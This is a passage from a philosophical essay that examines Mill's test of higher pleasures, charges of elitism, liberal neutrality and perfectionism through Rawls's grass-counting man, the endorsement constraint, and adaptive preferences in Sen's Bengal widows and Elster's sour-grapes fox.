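Mill defends settling such a question by majority vote on the grounds that we have no other way to tell which of two pains is sharper, or whether a pleasure is worth a certain amount of pain, than to ask people who have felt both. Crisp takes the judges' preferences to be evidence that poetry is better than push-pin, not what makes it better, so a majority could be wrong. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, agrees, though he notes that at least one interpreter thinks the judges' verdict is what makes a pleasure better.

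Mill knew that many people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure turn to the lower. Some of them, he says, give in to temptation from "infirmity of character", like people who ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others are enthusiastic about everything noble when young but later sink into indolence. Mill believes these people have already lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures by then, so they are not choosing the lower over the higher. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company give them no chance to use it.

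### What the judges cannot tell us

These explanations make it hard for anyone to testify against Mill. If a judge who knows both push-pin and poetry chooses push-pin, Mill can say she is weak-willed or no longer competent to judge. His argument is not quite circular, because we could test these explanations. A weak-willed person will usually admit that she chose the worse thing, and someone who has lost her taste for poetry will be bored when she reads it. A person who read poetry with delight, preferred push-pin and had no regrets would count against Mill. He says only that it "may be questioned" whether anyone equally open to both has ever calmly preferred the lower.

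Crisp makes the test more circular. He suggests that a competent judge must have enjoyed both pleasures "properly and to the right extent", so someone who would read Hegel only in preference to doing nothing does not qualify. But the test is meant to draw on the opinions of people who have tried both pleasures, and that person has tried Hegel. If we exclude everyone who finds philosophy barely enjoyable, it is no surprise that the rest rate it highly. Philosophers may also be poor judges of physical pleasure. Crisp quotes the philosopher Alan Ryan, who argued that a half-hearted sensualist cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery. Crisp answers that many philosophers he knows appreciate physical pleasures well, although he suspects that Mill did not.

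The judges' education raises a deeper problem because it changes what they need in order to be happy. Mill says that once people become conscious of their higher faculties, they do not regard anything as happiness that leaves those faculties out. An educated woman who plays push-pin when she would rather be reading may therefore enjoy it much less than someone who has never read a poem. Her preference is good evidence that she should not give up poetry, but weaker evidence that someone happy with push-pin would gain by acquiring her tastes. Mill's own concession weakens it further, since he grants that a being of higher faculties needs more to make it happy and is probably capable of more acute suffering.

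It is also unclear whether people's preferences are as strong as the fourth step requires. According to Saunders, the philosopher Kristin Schaupp argues that most people would not renounce chocolate or sex even for more reading or opera. Crisp would choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of mild massage, but he thinks Mill is wrong to make people choose between the two kinds of pleasure, because a human life has to combine both. He is also puzzled by the idea that no amount of a lower pleasure could match a higher one, because if we arrange experiences on a scale from the lowest bodily pleasure to the highest intellectual one, a small step somewhere on that scale must make an infinitely large difference.

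Saunders replies that Mill need not claim that a higher pleasure outweighs any quantity of a lower one. Someone who likes wine may choose a small glass of a better wine over a large glass of a worse one without ruling out that enough of the worse wine could make up the difference. On this reading, quality and quantity both count, which is easier to believe. But Mill then no longer has a complete answer to the oyster example. A contented future could outweigh a much better one if it lasted long enough or had enough people, so quality would decide the comparison only when the two futures were roughly equal in length and population.

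Saunders also thinks that Mill assumed, rather than tried to prove, that people prefer the higher pleasures, because his opponents already believed it. These opponents included Thomas Carlyle, who had ridiculed utilitarianism as "pig philosophy". Mill wanted to show them that a utilitarian could agree that poetry is more valuable than push-pin. If Saunders is right, we cannot use the remark about Socrates to persuade anyone who doubts that contented people are missing something.

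A civilization is much harder to sample than a pleasure. A judge can spend one evening on push-pin and the next on poetry, but she can grow up in only one society. A migrant comes closest to knowing two, but she knows the second as an adult who learned what to want in the first. The Savage in *Brave New World* is such a migrant, and he judges the feelies poorly. Mond is better placed because he knows both the feelies and *Othello*. But even he has lived only one life, as one of the most powerful men in the world, from which he can learn little about being a Delta. When we compare two possible futures, no judge has lived in either.

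If the contented population also had different minds, Mill's method would fail altogether, and it had arguably failed already in the case of the pig. Socrates has eaten and slept, but not with a pig's mind. People would refuse to become pigs, but they would be judging from the only side they know, which is Mill's objection to the fool. Suppose engineers altered a woman's mind so that she could live happily among such a population, then changed her back after ten years. She would remember both lives, but she would compare them using her restored tastes. If the engineers had asked her the day before changing her back, she might well have given the opposite answer. Asking more people like her would not help, because their answers could also depend on when they were asked.

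If the judges are only witnesses, as Crisp and Saunders think, this does not show that the two ways of living are equally good. One could still be much better, and it might even be the strange one. The critics of contentment would then be in the fool's position.

### Three charges of elitism

Mill's method seems most reliable for comparing things that many people in the same society have tried, such as reading and not reading. Even there, only some people count as judges. Crisp says that the charge of elitism is partly beside the point, since what matters is whether Mill's view is true, and the truth may be unpalatable. That is a fair answer to someone who merely dislikes the conclusion. But critics who accuse a perfectionist of elitism may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs its own answer: that she would give resources to the excellent few, that she thinks a few people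 know best how everyone should live, or that she despises the people she thinks fall short.

The complaint about resources fits the Nietzschean view, on which only the greatest achievers count. John Rawls attacked that view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it would not risk their freedom for other people's excellence.

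A milder view gives everyone's achievements some weight but counts the greater ones for more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, raising one person's achievement from 9 to 10 is worth as much as raising another's from 99 to 100 if we count everyone's progress equally, but the second step is worth more on the milder view. Thomas Nagel seems to hold a view of this kind, since he thinks no acceptable egalitarianism would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear just because not everyone can have them. Someone who agreed with him might call a contented future a failure merely because it had no Goethe, even if everyone in it lived fairly well.

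Egalitarian perfectionists separate the question of what makes a life good from the question of who should get it. Thomas Hurka wants the greatest development of all human beings, and thinks this usually, though not always, favours material equality. For example, a year of lessons takes a beginner much further than it takes a concert pianist, so if we count their progress equally, we will usually do more good by teaching the beginner. Richard Arneson, who starts from a list of objective goods, gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. According to the encyclopedia, some goods are also not scarce. Spinoza, for instance, held that one person's understanding does not reduce another's and may increase it.

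Christine Sypnowich, who defends equality on perfectionist grounds, argues in *Equality Renewed* that inequality is bad because it damages people's flourishing, leaving some ill-housed, ill-educated, unhappy or uncultured. In a 2023 essay that Queen's University quotes, she writes that anyone serious about equality must aim to "ensure we all live equally flourishing lives", not just give everyone the chance to. A perfectionist like her could object to a contented future even if everyone had an equal share, because everyone would lack the same things. So the complaint about resources is sound against Nietzsche, and to some extent against Nagel, but does not apply to perfectionists who count everyone's progress equally.

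The complaint that a few people claim to know best is harder to answer. Plato thought that only those who know the good are fit to rule. Crisp points out that Mill claims much less. Mill leaves it to each person to say whether an experience is pleasant. He does not want everyone to take up philosophy, since people who don't enjoy it gain nothing from it. He does not propose to force anyone either, and force would probably destroy the enjoyment anyway. Sypnowich also does not propose coercion, but she would introduce young people to pursuits they are not at first inclined to take up.

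A society that set out to make everyone flourish would need someone to say what flourishing is. *Beyond Choice* (Boston Review, 2023) is a reply to Sypnowich by a critic who is no great defender of neutrality either. The critic asks who determines which pursuits count as valuable in societies that readily dismiss the views of less educated people, and adds that people who are not flourishing usually have a clear idea of what would help them, such as equal status and a larger share of resources. In another reply to Sypnowich (Boston Review, 2023), a critic imagines enlightened capitalists and state officials setting up a Commission of Equal Flourishing with Sypnowich in charge. Everyone would flourish equally, but a ruling class would still make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp have a similar worry about the small group of researchers who classify humanity's possible futures.

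Sypnowich's answer is democratic debate about what counts as flourishing. That may work in a society whose members disagree, but the members of a contented society would presumably vote for the lives they already had. A perfectionist who accepted their vote would have to leave things as they were. If she rejected it, she would put her own judgment above that of almost everyone affected, however equally she meant to share the benefits. The egalitarians' replies therefore do not answer the complaint about who decides. That complaint gives a strong reason to deny that she has the standing to act on her opinion, though it does not show that she is wrong about what the contented people are missing.

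The complaint about contempt concerns the attitude behind the verdict. Mill invited it by writing of fools, dunces and beings of an "inferior type". Martha Nussbaum, quoted in the encyclopedia, makes a more careful version of the complaint about governments. She says that people's doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that a state which publicly denigrates a doctrine suggests that its followers are "less worthy than other citizens." One reply, also reported in the encyclopedia, is that people can revise their views, so a state that openly gives its reasons for favouring a way of life treats its citizens as able to weigh those reasons.

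This reply works better for a reasoned argument than for a slogan. In either case, any insult comes from how someone expresses the verdict. A woman may wish that her brother had kept up the piano without thinking any less of him. The verdict may offend people alive now, even though the people of the distant future will not be there to hear it. A man who spends his evenings much as everyone would in the contented future could reasonably be hurt to read that a world full of such evenings would be a catastrophe.

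### Expecting too little of people

Refusing to judge can be condescending too. Mill makes this point in discussing the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, whose critics said his doctrine of pleasure was fit only for swine. The Epicureans replied that their critics were the ones degrading human nature, because they assumed that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. Similarly, someone who says that soma and the feelies are good enough for the Deltas may be assuming that the Deltas could not want or manage anything better.

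Mill did not assume this about the people of his own time. He saw no reason why everyone born in a civilized country should not have enough education to take an intelligent interest in nature, art, poetry and history, and he blamed "wretched education" and wretched social arrangements for most people's lack of it. Boston Review's *The Art of Equality* makes the related point that socialists have taught people to think of themselves as equals, and that this art weakens "when we lower our expectations." A teacher who never gives her class a difficult book because they seem happy without one is not respecting their choice, because they have not had the chance to make it.

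This is a good reply to anyone who defends contentment out of a low opinion of the contented, such as Mond, who thinks most people cannot cope with more leisure, let alone with *Othello*. It is a poor reply to Bentham, whose point was that push-pin is harmless and gives people pleasure, whatever else they might be capable of. It also fails against the critic who imagined the Commission of Equal Flourishing. He describes a twin brother of the painter Raphael who is just as free to develop his talents and chooses not to. The critic does not think that painting was beyond the twin, but he sees nothing to regret in the choice. He may be wrong about that, because the world has lost some paintings and perhaps the twin has lost something as well.

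## The man who counts blades of grass: neutrality and endorsement

Raphael's twin may have found something better to do than paint. This is harder to believe of a man Rawls (1999) describes in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. The man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in regularly shaped areas such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and has an unusual gift for solving difficult mathematical problems, which is how he earns his living.

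Rawls concludes that this man's good is a plan of life in which counting grass has an especially prominent place. For Rawls, a person's good is set by the most rational plan open to him, the one he would choose with full knowledge of the facts and after careful thought. This definition leaves open what the plan contains. Rawls would first look for other explanations, for example that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid dealing with people. But if the man by nature enjoys only counting, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls sees no better plan for him.

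Rawls does not think most people are like this. According to his Aristotelian Principle, people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy complex activities more than simple ones, so someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic will usually prefer algebra. He calls the grass counter a fanciful case and uses him only to show that his definition of a person's good does not depend on this principle. One such exception is easy to accept, but if a whole civilization of gifted people preferred counting to algebra, Rawls's own psychology would give us reason to suspect that something had happened to them.

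Later philosophers have used the man for another purpose. Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, calls him the classic example of someone with a desire so odd that satisfying it hardly seems to do him any good. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud comes a close second. Bruckner says we find it difficult to see what the man sees in counting. That difficulty depends on us as well as on the grass, and someone with no ear for music could have the same difficulty seeing what others enjoy in a concert.

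Since Rawls stipulates that nobody can change the man, no policy could help him by trying to change him. To use him as a test case for politics, we have to suppose instead that he would come to love mathematics if someone pushed him towards it. A perfectionist will think this would improve his life. A defender of liberal neutrality can agree, but will deny that a government may push him for that reason.

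### Three kinds of neutrality

Suppose a government offers an income for life to anyone who does mathematics full time, and pays for it out of general taxes. Whether the offer is neutral depends on what we mean by the word:

- Neutrality of effect: a policy must not make one way of life easier, more popular or more successful than others.
- Neutrality of aim: officials must not act in order to promote one way of life over others.
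- Neutrality of justification: the case for a policy must not rest on the claim that one way of life is better than others.

| Policy and reason | Effect | Aim | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The income, because mathematics makes for a better life than counting grass | Not neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| The income, because the country is short of engineers | Not neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
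| The income, to draw counters off the lawns, where they keep fighting with footballers | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| A fence around newly sown lawns, to let the grass grow | Not neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

Even the fence is not neutral in its effects, because it makes life harder for people who count grass. Tahzib's *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019) reports that almost everyone in the debate rejects neutrality of effect, because any law will help some ways of life more than others and so no state could be neutral in this sense.

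Most defenders of neutrality mean neutrality of justification. The case of the footballers shows a weakness in it. Anyone can accept keeping the peace as a reason, but the government is still deliberately drawing people out of one way of life and into another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a state promotes a religion to secure civil peace, and it notes that some defenders now want a rule about aims as well. Aims are hard to check because officials often have several at once and need not reveal them. Tahzib suggests that neutrality has all three dimensions and comes in degrees. He is a perfectionist, and offers this as the most sympathetic account of an ideal he rejects.

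### What officials owe the grass counter

Charles Larmore defends neutrality by appealing to respect for persons, who are distinctive because they can think and act on the basis of reasons. To respect someone, he argues, is to insist that political principles "be as justifiable to that person as they are to us." The grass counter pays taxes towards the mathematicians' income, and he may ask why. If an official cites the shortage of engineers, he can weigh her answer without giving up his view of life, but if she says that counting grass is a waste of a life, she relies on the claim he denies.

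She may try to persuade him and fail. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls thinks that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different conclusions about how to live, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes this "reasonable pluralism" as effectively permanent in modern societies. On this view, the grass counter can be mistaken without being unreasonable, and a government should not treat his mistake as a reason to override him.

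Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism), argues from equality. A government must show equal concern and respect for all its citizens, he says, and it fails to do so if it prefers one conception of the good life because officials think it nobler or because most people hold it. He later defended a right to "ethical independence". He accepts that other people's examples and opinions will always influence us, but thinks this influence should come from the free choices of millions of people and not be imposed by a majority through law. On this view, the government may not tax the man to stop him counting blades of grass, even though his neighbours may ridicule him until he gives it up.

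These arguments depend on how reasonable a view must be to earn a government's respect. Steven Wall, a perfectionist, compares several standards in his Stanford encyclopedia entry. Under a demanding one, a view earns respect only if its holders would keep it after learning new facts and examining it critically. The grass counter might pass, since Rawls's definition already assumes careful thought. Many other people would not, and the state could then favour better-supported views over theirs. Under an undemanding standard, any view earns respect if it comes from a person's effort to find meaning in life. This protects almost everyone, including people who live by astrology, but it has little to do with their ability to respond to reasons. Wall suspects that no standard can both give that ability real weight and support neutrality as broad as its defenders want.

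Nussbaum's point about doctrines and the search for meaning helps the grass counter more than most contented people. He lives for counting, whereas a man who watches whatever is on in the evening may have no opinion about whether it is worth watching. A government that tempted the viewer out to a concert would not be attacking anything he stands for. So the argument from respect is a better defence of a society of enthusiasts, however odd their enthusiasms, than of a society of people who have merely drifted into their pleasures.

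Rawls also worried that people would lose their self-respect if the state treated their pursuits as inferior. He defines self-respect as including a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and the people of a contented future presumably have that conviction. Wall replies that the real good may be merited self-respect, which requires a life that actually is worthwhile. Like most perfectionist replies, this one is only as strong as the perfectionist's judgment about which lives are worthwhile.

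Joseph Raz is a perfectionist who tries to keep what is attractive in neutrality. He thinks there are many good and incompatible ways to live, so a state can promote the good without driving everyone towards the same life. He also thinks autonomy is valuable when people use it to choose among good options, and that keeping worthless options available adds nothing to that value. On his view, a state may pay for mathematics but should not force anyone to do it, because coercion is justified only to prevent harm. Wall suggests a limited principle of neutrality that is consistent with Raz's view, on which the state should be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank. These might include a life of number theory and a life of playing the violin, but the state need not be neutral between either of them and counting grass.

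Perfectionists also doubt that an environment free of government influence is possible. George Sher points out that every government shapes its citizens' preferences and incentives, whether or not it means to. The lawns where the man counts blades of grass may exist only because a city council sowed them. Ronald Dworkin could reply that sowing a park for everyone's use differs from sowing it to make people better. That is true, but the difference lies in the council's reasons, and the man's choices may be equally free in both cases.

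### Manipulation, paternalism and illegitimacy

Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that perfectionist policies are manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate, even when they force nobody to do anything. Billingham replies that some forms of perfectionism can avoid all three charges.

Quong bases the charge of manipulation on an account from Robert Nozick. One person manipulates another if she deliberately changes his situation to make him choose something he would not otherwise have chosen, and he preferred the situation as it was. Suppose the government takes £500 a year from the grass counter and uses it to make classes in number theory cheaper. He would rather have kept the money, which he could have spent on the classes or on anything else. If the lower price leads him to enrol, the government has manipulated him. Raz says that manipulation violates autonomy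 just as coercion does, so Quong thinks Raz must give up either his liberalism or his perfectionism.

Billingham observes that this works only if the man had a right to keep the £500. According to Raz, people owe one another the range of good options that autonomy requires, so a tax that pays for those options takes only what the man already owed. This reply succeeds only if people would lack those options without government help. In a city full of mathematicians, people could learn mathematics anyway. But Raz's duty could be strongest in the society with the least demand for the options it provides. In a contented future where nobody wanted to learn mathematics, perhaps nobody would teach it, and a child with the grass counter's gift might never hear of number theory.

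Quong asks why the government needs to do anything if everyone already has a fair share of resources. A man who wants to learn mathematics can pay for lessons. If the government says that he is too irrational or weak-willed to do so, it makes a negative judgment about his ability to pursue his own good, which is what Quong means by paternalism. Quong allows an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone acts rationally, but he thinks that few perfectionist policies qualify. Galleries, concerts and adult classes can usually turn away people who do not pay.

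Matthew Kramer objects that a subsidy need not imply that people lack any capacity, just as a shopkeeper can set prices to suit her customers' dispositions without thinking them incompetent. Billingham rejects the comparison because a government that changes people's incentives to save them from worse choices still fits Quong's definition of paternalism. A government has a better defence if it funds mathematics because it wants theorems to exist, since it isn't trying to improve the man's life. It also seems possible to tell people about something new to them without doubting their ability to choose.

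Kramer objects to governments that try to improve their citizens, comparing them to a village busybody who hands out boxes of homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live with propriety. Tahzib answers that this begs the question. The busybody is annoying because her neighbours' conduct is none of her business, while perfectionists such as Tahzib, Raz and Wall believe that the state has a duty to help its citizens live well. Tahzib is right that the comparison cannot settle whether the state has this duty, but he still has to show where the duty comes from.

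The charge of illegitimacy is that political power must be justifiable to all reasonable citizens, and that perfectionist reasons cannot justify it to all of them. Quong imagines the citizens of a well-ordered liberal society and asks which reasons they would endorse. Billingham points out that a perfectionist can instead imagine citizens who agree on some judgments about the good life as well as on justice. Laws based on those judgments would then be justifiable to every citizen who counts as reasonable. He argues that Quong has given no adequate reason for preferring his own imaginary citizens. This is a fair reply. But Billingham also recognizes that there may be no way to choose between the two groups, in which case neither side has shown anything about what a government may do to the real grass counter.

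### Disagreement about justice

Perfectionists also reply with the asymmetry objection. Defenders of neutrality say that a state may not act on disputed views about how to live, yet they let it act on views about justice, which people also dispute. McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*, thinks that every opponent of perfectionism has to explain this difference, and that the usual explanations fail. The objection is powerful here because far more people would agree that counting grass is a poor use of a gifted life than would agree on any rate of income tax.

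Brian Barry argued that nobody can be certain enough of any conception of the good to impose it. McDevitt answers that we have similar reasons to doubt our principles of justice. Quong argues that people who disagree about justice still share basic premises and differ over what follows from them, whereas disagreement about the good extends to the premises themselves. McDevitt objects that this is true only of idealized citizens, since real people do not all start from the idea that everyone is free and equal. Arguments about competence face the same problem, because states too clumsy to promote good lives may also be too clumsy to enforce justice.

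McDevitt is nevertheless an anti-perfectionist. He asks what people could agree on, rather than what they do agree on. He argues that they could agree to treat justice as a set of constraints but could not agree on the good, because judgments about the good depend on metaphysical commitments. This is plausible for the claim that the best life is one of prayer, but less so for judgments about grass counting, since an atheist and a bishop can both think little of it without settling their disagreement about God.

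Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, builds a political view on uncontroversial judgments about the good life. His main opponent, Gerald Gaus, holds that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Gaus argues that anti-smoking policies fail this test because people who all value health may still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. Mang wants the state to rely on qualified judgments, such as that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". The state would support many valuable ways of life at once without ranking them, using tax money but no direct coercion.

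The words "if not all" leave room for exceptions. Mang mentions hermits who no longer value human company and musicians who may need hard drugs to do their best work. The grass counter could be another, so Mang's state could fund mathematics for the many people who would benefit without claiming to know that he would, though he would still have to pay for it. But Mang's method is of little use to someone who thinks a contented future is missing something. Almost everyone agrees that friendship is good and drug addiction is bad, and a contented future could have plenty of friendship and little addiction. Its critics think it lacks other things, whose value is much more controversial.

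Tahzib makes a more ambitious argument, using Rawls's own example of counting grass as part of a case for perfectionism. He starts from Rawls's imagined choice of principles, in which people know neither their place in society nor their beliefs about the good. Laborde (2024) explains in *A perfectionist original position?* that Tahzib adds two assumptions. The people choosing want to flourish more rather than less, and they know that some ways of life involve more flourishing than others. He thinks they would be very afraid of ending up with a life of drug addiction or of counting grass. In his view, they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, as in Rawls's theory, but would then let the state promote good lives even if this left the poorest with somewhat less income.

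Laborde doubts the basic liberties would remain secure in Tahzib's state. She imagines a religious cult whose members obey their leader blindly and kill themselves to prove their devotion. People who were very afraid of bad lives might want to restrict the cult's freedom to preach and assemble. Rawls can resist this because he assumes people have a higher-order interest in forming and revising their own views of the good. Tahzib assumes they want to flourish, and these two interests can conflict. He insists his state would do only modest things, such as fund the arts, but Laborde finds no guarantee of this in his starting assumptions. People who feared a wasted life enough to restrict a cult might also restrict their descendants' freedom to settle for contentment.

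Neutralists might defend the asymmetry on practical grounds instead. A state must have some tax rate and some law of property, so officials cannot avoid acting on disputed views about justice, but they don't need a view about whether grass is worth counting. This seems a good defence of neutrality in everyday politics, where a government can usually leave such questions alone.

### Whether he has to value it

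A different objection to perfectionist policy rests on the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless he comes to value it. Will Kymlicka argues that living by other people's values does not improve a person's life if he does not share them. On this view, even if a government is allowed to improve the grass counter's life, it may be unable to. If he spends thirty years on number theory and never sees the point of it, he has gained nothing. The claim is most convincing about religion, since prayer hardly seems to improve the life of someone who thinks it meaningless.

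Ronald Dworkin supports the constraint with his challenge model. On this model, a good life has "the inherent value of a skilled performance of living", much as a dance can be good even though nothing remains of it. A person lives well by responding well to the circumstances he faces. The response has to be his own, so he does not live well by going through motions someone else has chosen for him. Ronald Dworkin even objects to governments that remove bad options and leave people to choose among the rest, because he thinks a challenge is no better for having been "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized by others in advance."

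Some goods, however, seem to benefit people who do not value them. The grass counter, for example, already solves difficult problems for money. Suppose he thinks this work is worthless, and one of his solutions is a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. According to the constraint, the proof adds nothing to his life apart from the fee. It seems more natural to say he has achieved something, though the achievement would be worth more to him if he cared. Wall and other critics think that defenders of the constraint generalize too quickly from cases like prayer.

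A weaker version of the constraint requires only that a person not feel alienated from what he is doing. In the Stanford encyclopedia's example, people with no opinion about art visit museums because the government gives them a tax break. They do not value the visits, but they may still benefit from them. This version would allow many such benefits in a contented future. People there who have never heard a string quartet have no objection to quartets, and many of them might gain from hearing one before forming any view of its worth.

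Thomas Hurka argues that the constraint is a much stronger objection to forcing people into an activity than to keeping them out of one. If the city fenced off every lawn, the man could still do anything else he thought worthwhile. In Rawls's version of the story this would be cruel, because nothing else gives him pleasure. In the altered version he might take up mathematics and come to value it. Ronald Dworkin's objection to narrowing the challenge is meant to rule out the fence too, but it is hard to apply consistently. Parents, schools and laws narrow every child's options before she can choose among them, and many lives go better as a result.

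If any approval were enough, a government could also satisfy the constraint by conditioning people to love whatever it chose for them. Huxley's Deltas, for example, approve of their lives because recordings taught them to while they slept. Ronald Dworkin rules this out by requiring that endorsement be genuine, which excludes hypnosis and brainwashing, and that the person still be able to reflect on the merits of the change. This requirement is sensible whether the method is sleep-teaching or a persuasive AI, but it applies equally to the satisfaction people feel in a contented future, which may also result from conditioning.

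Not all pressure corrupts endorsement in this way. Ronald Dworkin accepts that a child whose parents make her practise music may later agree that it improved her life, and that she has lost little if she never does. The grass counter might resent a compulsory term of number theory but choose to continue when it ended, and from then on he would satisfy the constraint. So the constraint allows some compulsion, provided it is brief and mild enough that someone who never endorses it has lost little. Later approval is still imperfect evidence that the compulsion was right, because people tend to grow fond of what they have spent years doing. A mathematician made to count grass for long enough might also come to approve of doing so.

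The endorsement constraint implies that mathematics is good for the man only if he values it, but not that counting grass is good for him because he values it. Someone can therefore accept the constraint and still think that a contented future is a failure, because its people value things of little worth. The constraint gives a reason against overruling them, since what outsiders force on them might do them no good. It gives hardly any reason against choosing a different future beforehand, because people who grew up with mathematics and loved it would satisfy the constraint as fully as the contented people do.

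The challenge model is even less helpful to defenders of contentment. A founding generation that removed every difficulty from its descendants' lives would narrow and simplify their challenge in advance, which is what Ronald Dworkin objected to. The model is also a disputed account of the good life, criticized by Richard Arneson and others, so a government that used it to justify policies would itself violate neutrality.

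### Making one kind of society permanent

Neutrality restrains only political power, so a philosopher who calls the grass counter's life a poor one does not violate it. The best arguments for neutrality also don't require that judgment to be false. Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons*, contrasts two arguments for leaving people's choices alone. One is that interference makes their lives worse, and the other is that it disrespects them, which may be true even if it makes their lives better. Someone who defends neutrality by appealing to respect can therefore accept everything the perfectionist believes about the value of counting grass and doing mathematics.

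Some defenders of neutrality do not apply it to all government policy. Rawls requires it for "constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice", and Barry also applies it to constitutions rather than to ordinary legislation. On such a view, a parliament might fund concerts because they enrich people's lives. But even this narrow principle would cover a government or founding generation that decided which kind of society to make permanent, because a decision about which ways of life will be open to people in a million years is a constitutional one.

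The practical defence of the asymmetry does not help here. An ordinary government can avoid having an official view about grass, but a generation with the power to fix the future cannot avoid affecting which kinds of life survive. It may establish a contented society for ever, prevent one, or do nothing and leave the outcome to another group or to drift. Neutrality can at most require that the founders not justify their choice by claiming that one way of life is better. Founders who make contentment permanent because they think satisfaction is all that matters violate this requirement as clearly as founders who want a civilization of mathematicians.

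Neutral founders could still ask which arrangements are least likely to lead to war or slavery. They could also appeal to the interest that Rawls thinks everyone has in being able to form and revise a view of the good. This interest gives them a reason not to make any way of life permanent, whether contented or heroic, but no reason to hope that their descendants will choose algebra over counting blades of grass. It therefore supports much the same caution as Bostrom's advice to keep options open.

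Simon Clarke, writing in the same exchange as Schefczyk, defends neutrality with a version of Pascal's wager. We do not know whether the truth about the good life would justify oppression, as it might if there were a God who demanded a particular kind of worship. Only a perfectionist government would have to act on that truth. Clarke concludes that we should choose neutrality, because avoiding oppression matters much more than the benefits of perfectionist policies. This is reasonable when the benefits are better museums. The argument is much weaker when the choice is permanent, since Moorhouse and MacAskill think a free and happy society might miss more than half of the value it could have had. The danger of oppression is also greater, because nobody could later undo it. If both mistakes are that serious, the wager supports putting off the permanent choice for as long as possible.

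Neutrality might also do little to keep a contented society open once it existed. Larmore's argument applies only to disputed views of the good, and Schefczyk allows governments to promote values that everyone shares, even if people share them for different reasons. If everybody loved counting grass, the government could remain neutral while paying for new lawns, but not while paying for mathematics because mathematics was better. The Stanford encyclopedia raises a similar problem about a state that promotes a religion with its citizens' firm support, which hardly looks neutral despite the consensus.

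Founders who shape their descendants' tastes can create such a consensus and then cite it as proof that they acted legitimately. So justifying the founding choice to the people it produces is not enough. The founders must also justify it to their contemporaries who object, and they must leave their descendants able to object. That probably requires teaching subjects that hardly anyone wants to learn, such as algebra, in case a child is born who would prefer them.

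## Widows in Bengal who reported good health: contentment and autonomy

People's wants can shrink to fit their circumstances without any founders planning it. In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, far fewer of the widows than of the widowers described their health as poor. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cites this result as a warning against judging how well people are by asking them. On his reading, the widows were no healthier than the widowers but had learned to expect so little that they did not count their ailments as bad health. The result probably comes from *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949).

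This reading assumes that the widows really were no healthier. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) cites studies from India and Bangladesh that found a bias against women and girls in nutrition, medical care and survival. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average. Asking women how they felt could not have revealed this. But the mortality disadvantage that Sen calls clear is at ages below 35, and many widows are older. Remarriage could also distort the comparison. If healthy widowers usually remarried and healthy widows did not, the remaining widowers would include a disproportionate number of old and sick men.

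It is also unclear what the widows meant by their answers. Sen mentions the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer about her family's welfare. A question about health is more concrete, but a widow who lived on her relatives' goodwill may have thought it unwise to complain to a stranger. If so, she was being discreet, and we cannot tell from her answer whether she was contented.

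Sen himself shows how badly a survey from those years could mislead. One investigator asked people receiving cooked food during the 1943 famine which of their relatives had died, and concluded that the famine had killed more men than women. More complete data showed no such difference from normal years. Relief officials were suspicious of feeding able-bodied men, so the investigator had questioned more women than men, and a woman typically has more male than female immediate relatives, counting her husband.

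The 1944 survey is therefore weak evidence about what those particular widows felt. Sen's argument does not depend on knowing this, because illness and hunger harm a person whether or not she mentions them. A widow who sincerely said she was well could still have been seriously ill.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster gave the name "adaptive preferences" to preferences that people form this way, by adjusting what they want to what they can get. His model is the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. In Baber's retelling in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), the fox finds that the grapes are out of reach, comes to believe that they are not worth having, and so stops feeling frustrated. When the grapes later come within reach, he jumps for them. The fox never decides to change his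 mind, and he would not accept "because I can't reach them" as his reason for disliking grapes.

Elster contrasts this with what he calls character planning, in which a person deliberately gets rid of a desire she cannot satisfy. Baber describes doing something similar on a diet. She has trained herself to walk past the bread and the cheese counter and no longer yearns for either, but she knows she would eat both if they did not make her gain weight. She and the fox have both escaped frustration, but she remembers what she gave up and why, so she would notice if someone invented a low-calorie Stilton. A fox who sincerely believes that grapes are sour has less reason to check whether they have come within reach.

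Elster prefers character planning because the planner acts as a rational, autonomous agent. Baber is less sure, because she thinks autonomy is valuable only as a means to getting what one prefers. Deceiving oneself takes less effort than disciplining oneself, so the fox may have the better method if the grapes will always be out of reach. This seems right for an individual but is less convincing for a whole society, where things that nobody can have today may become possible later, and people who have forgotten wanting them will not ask for them.

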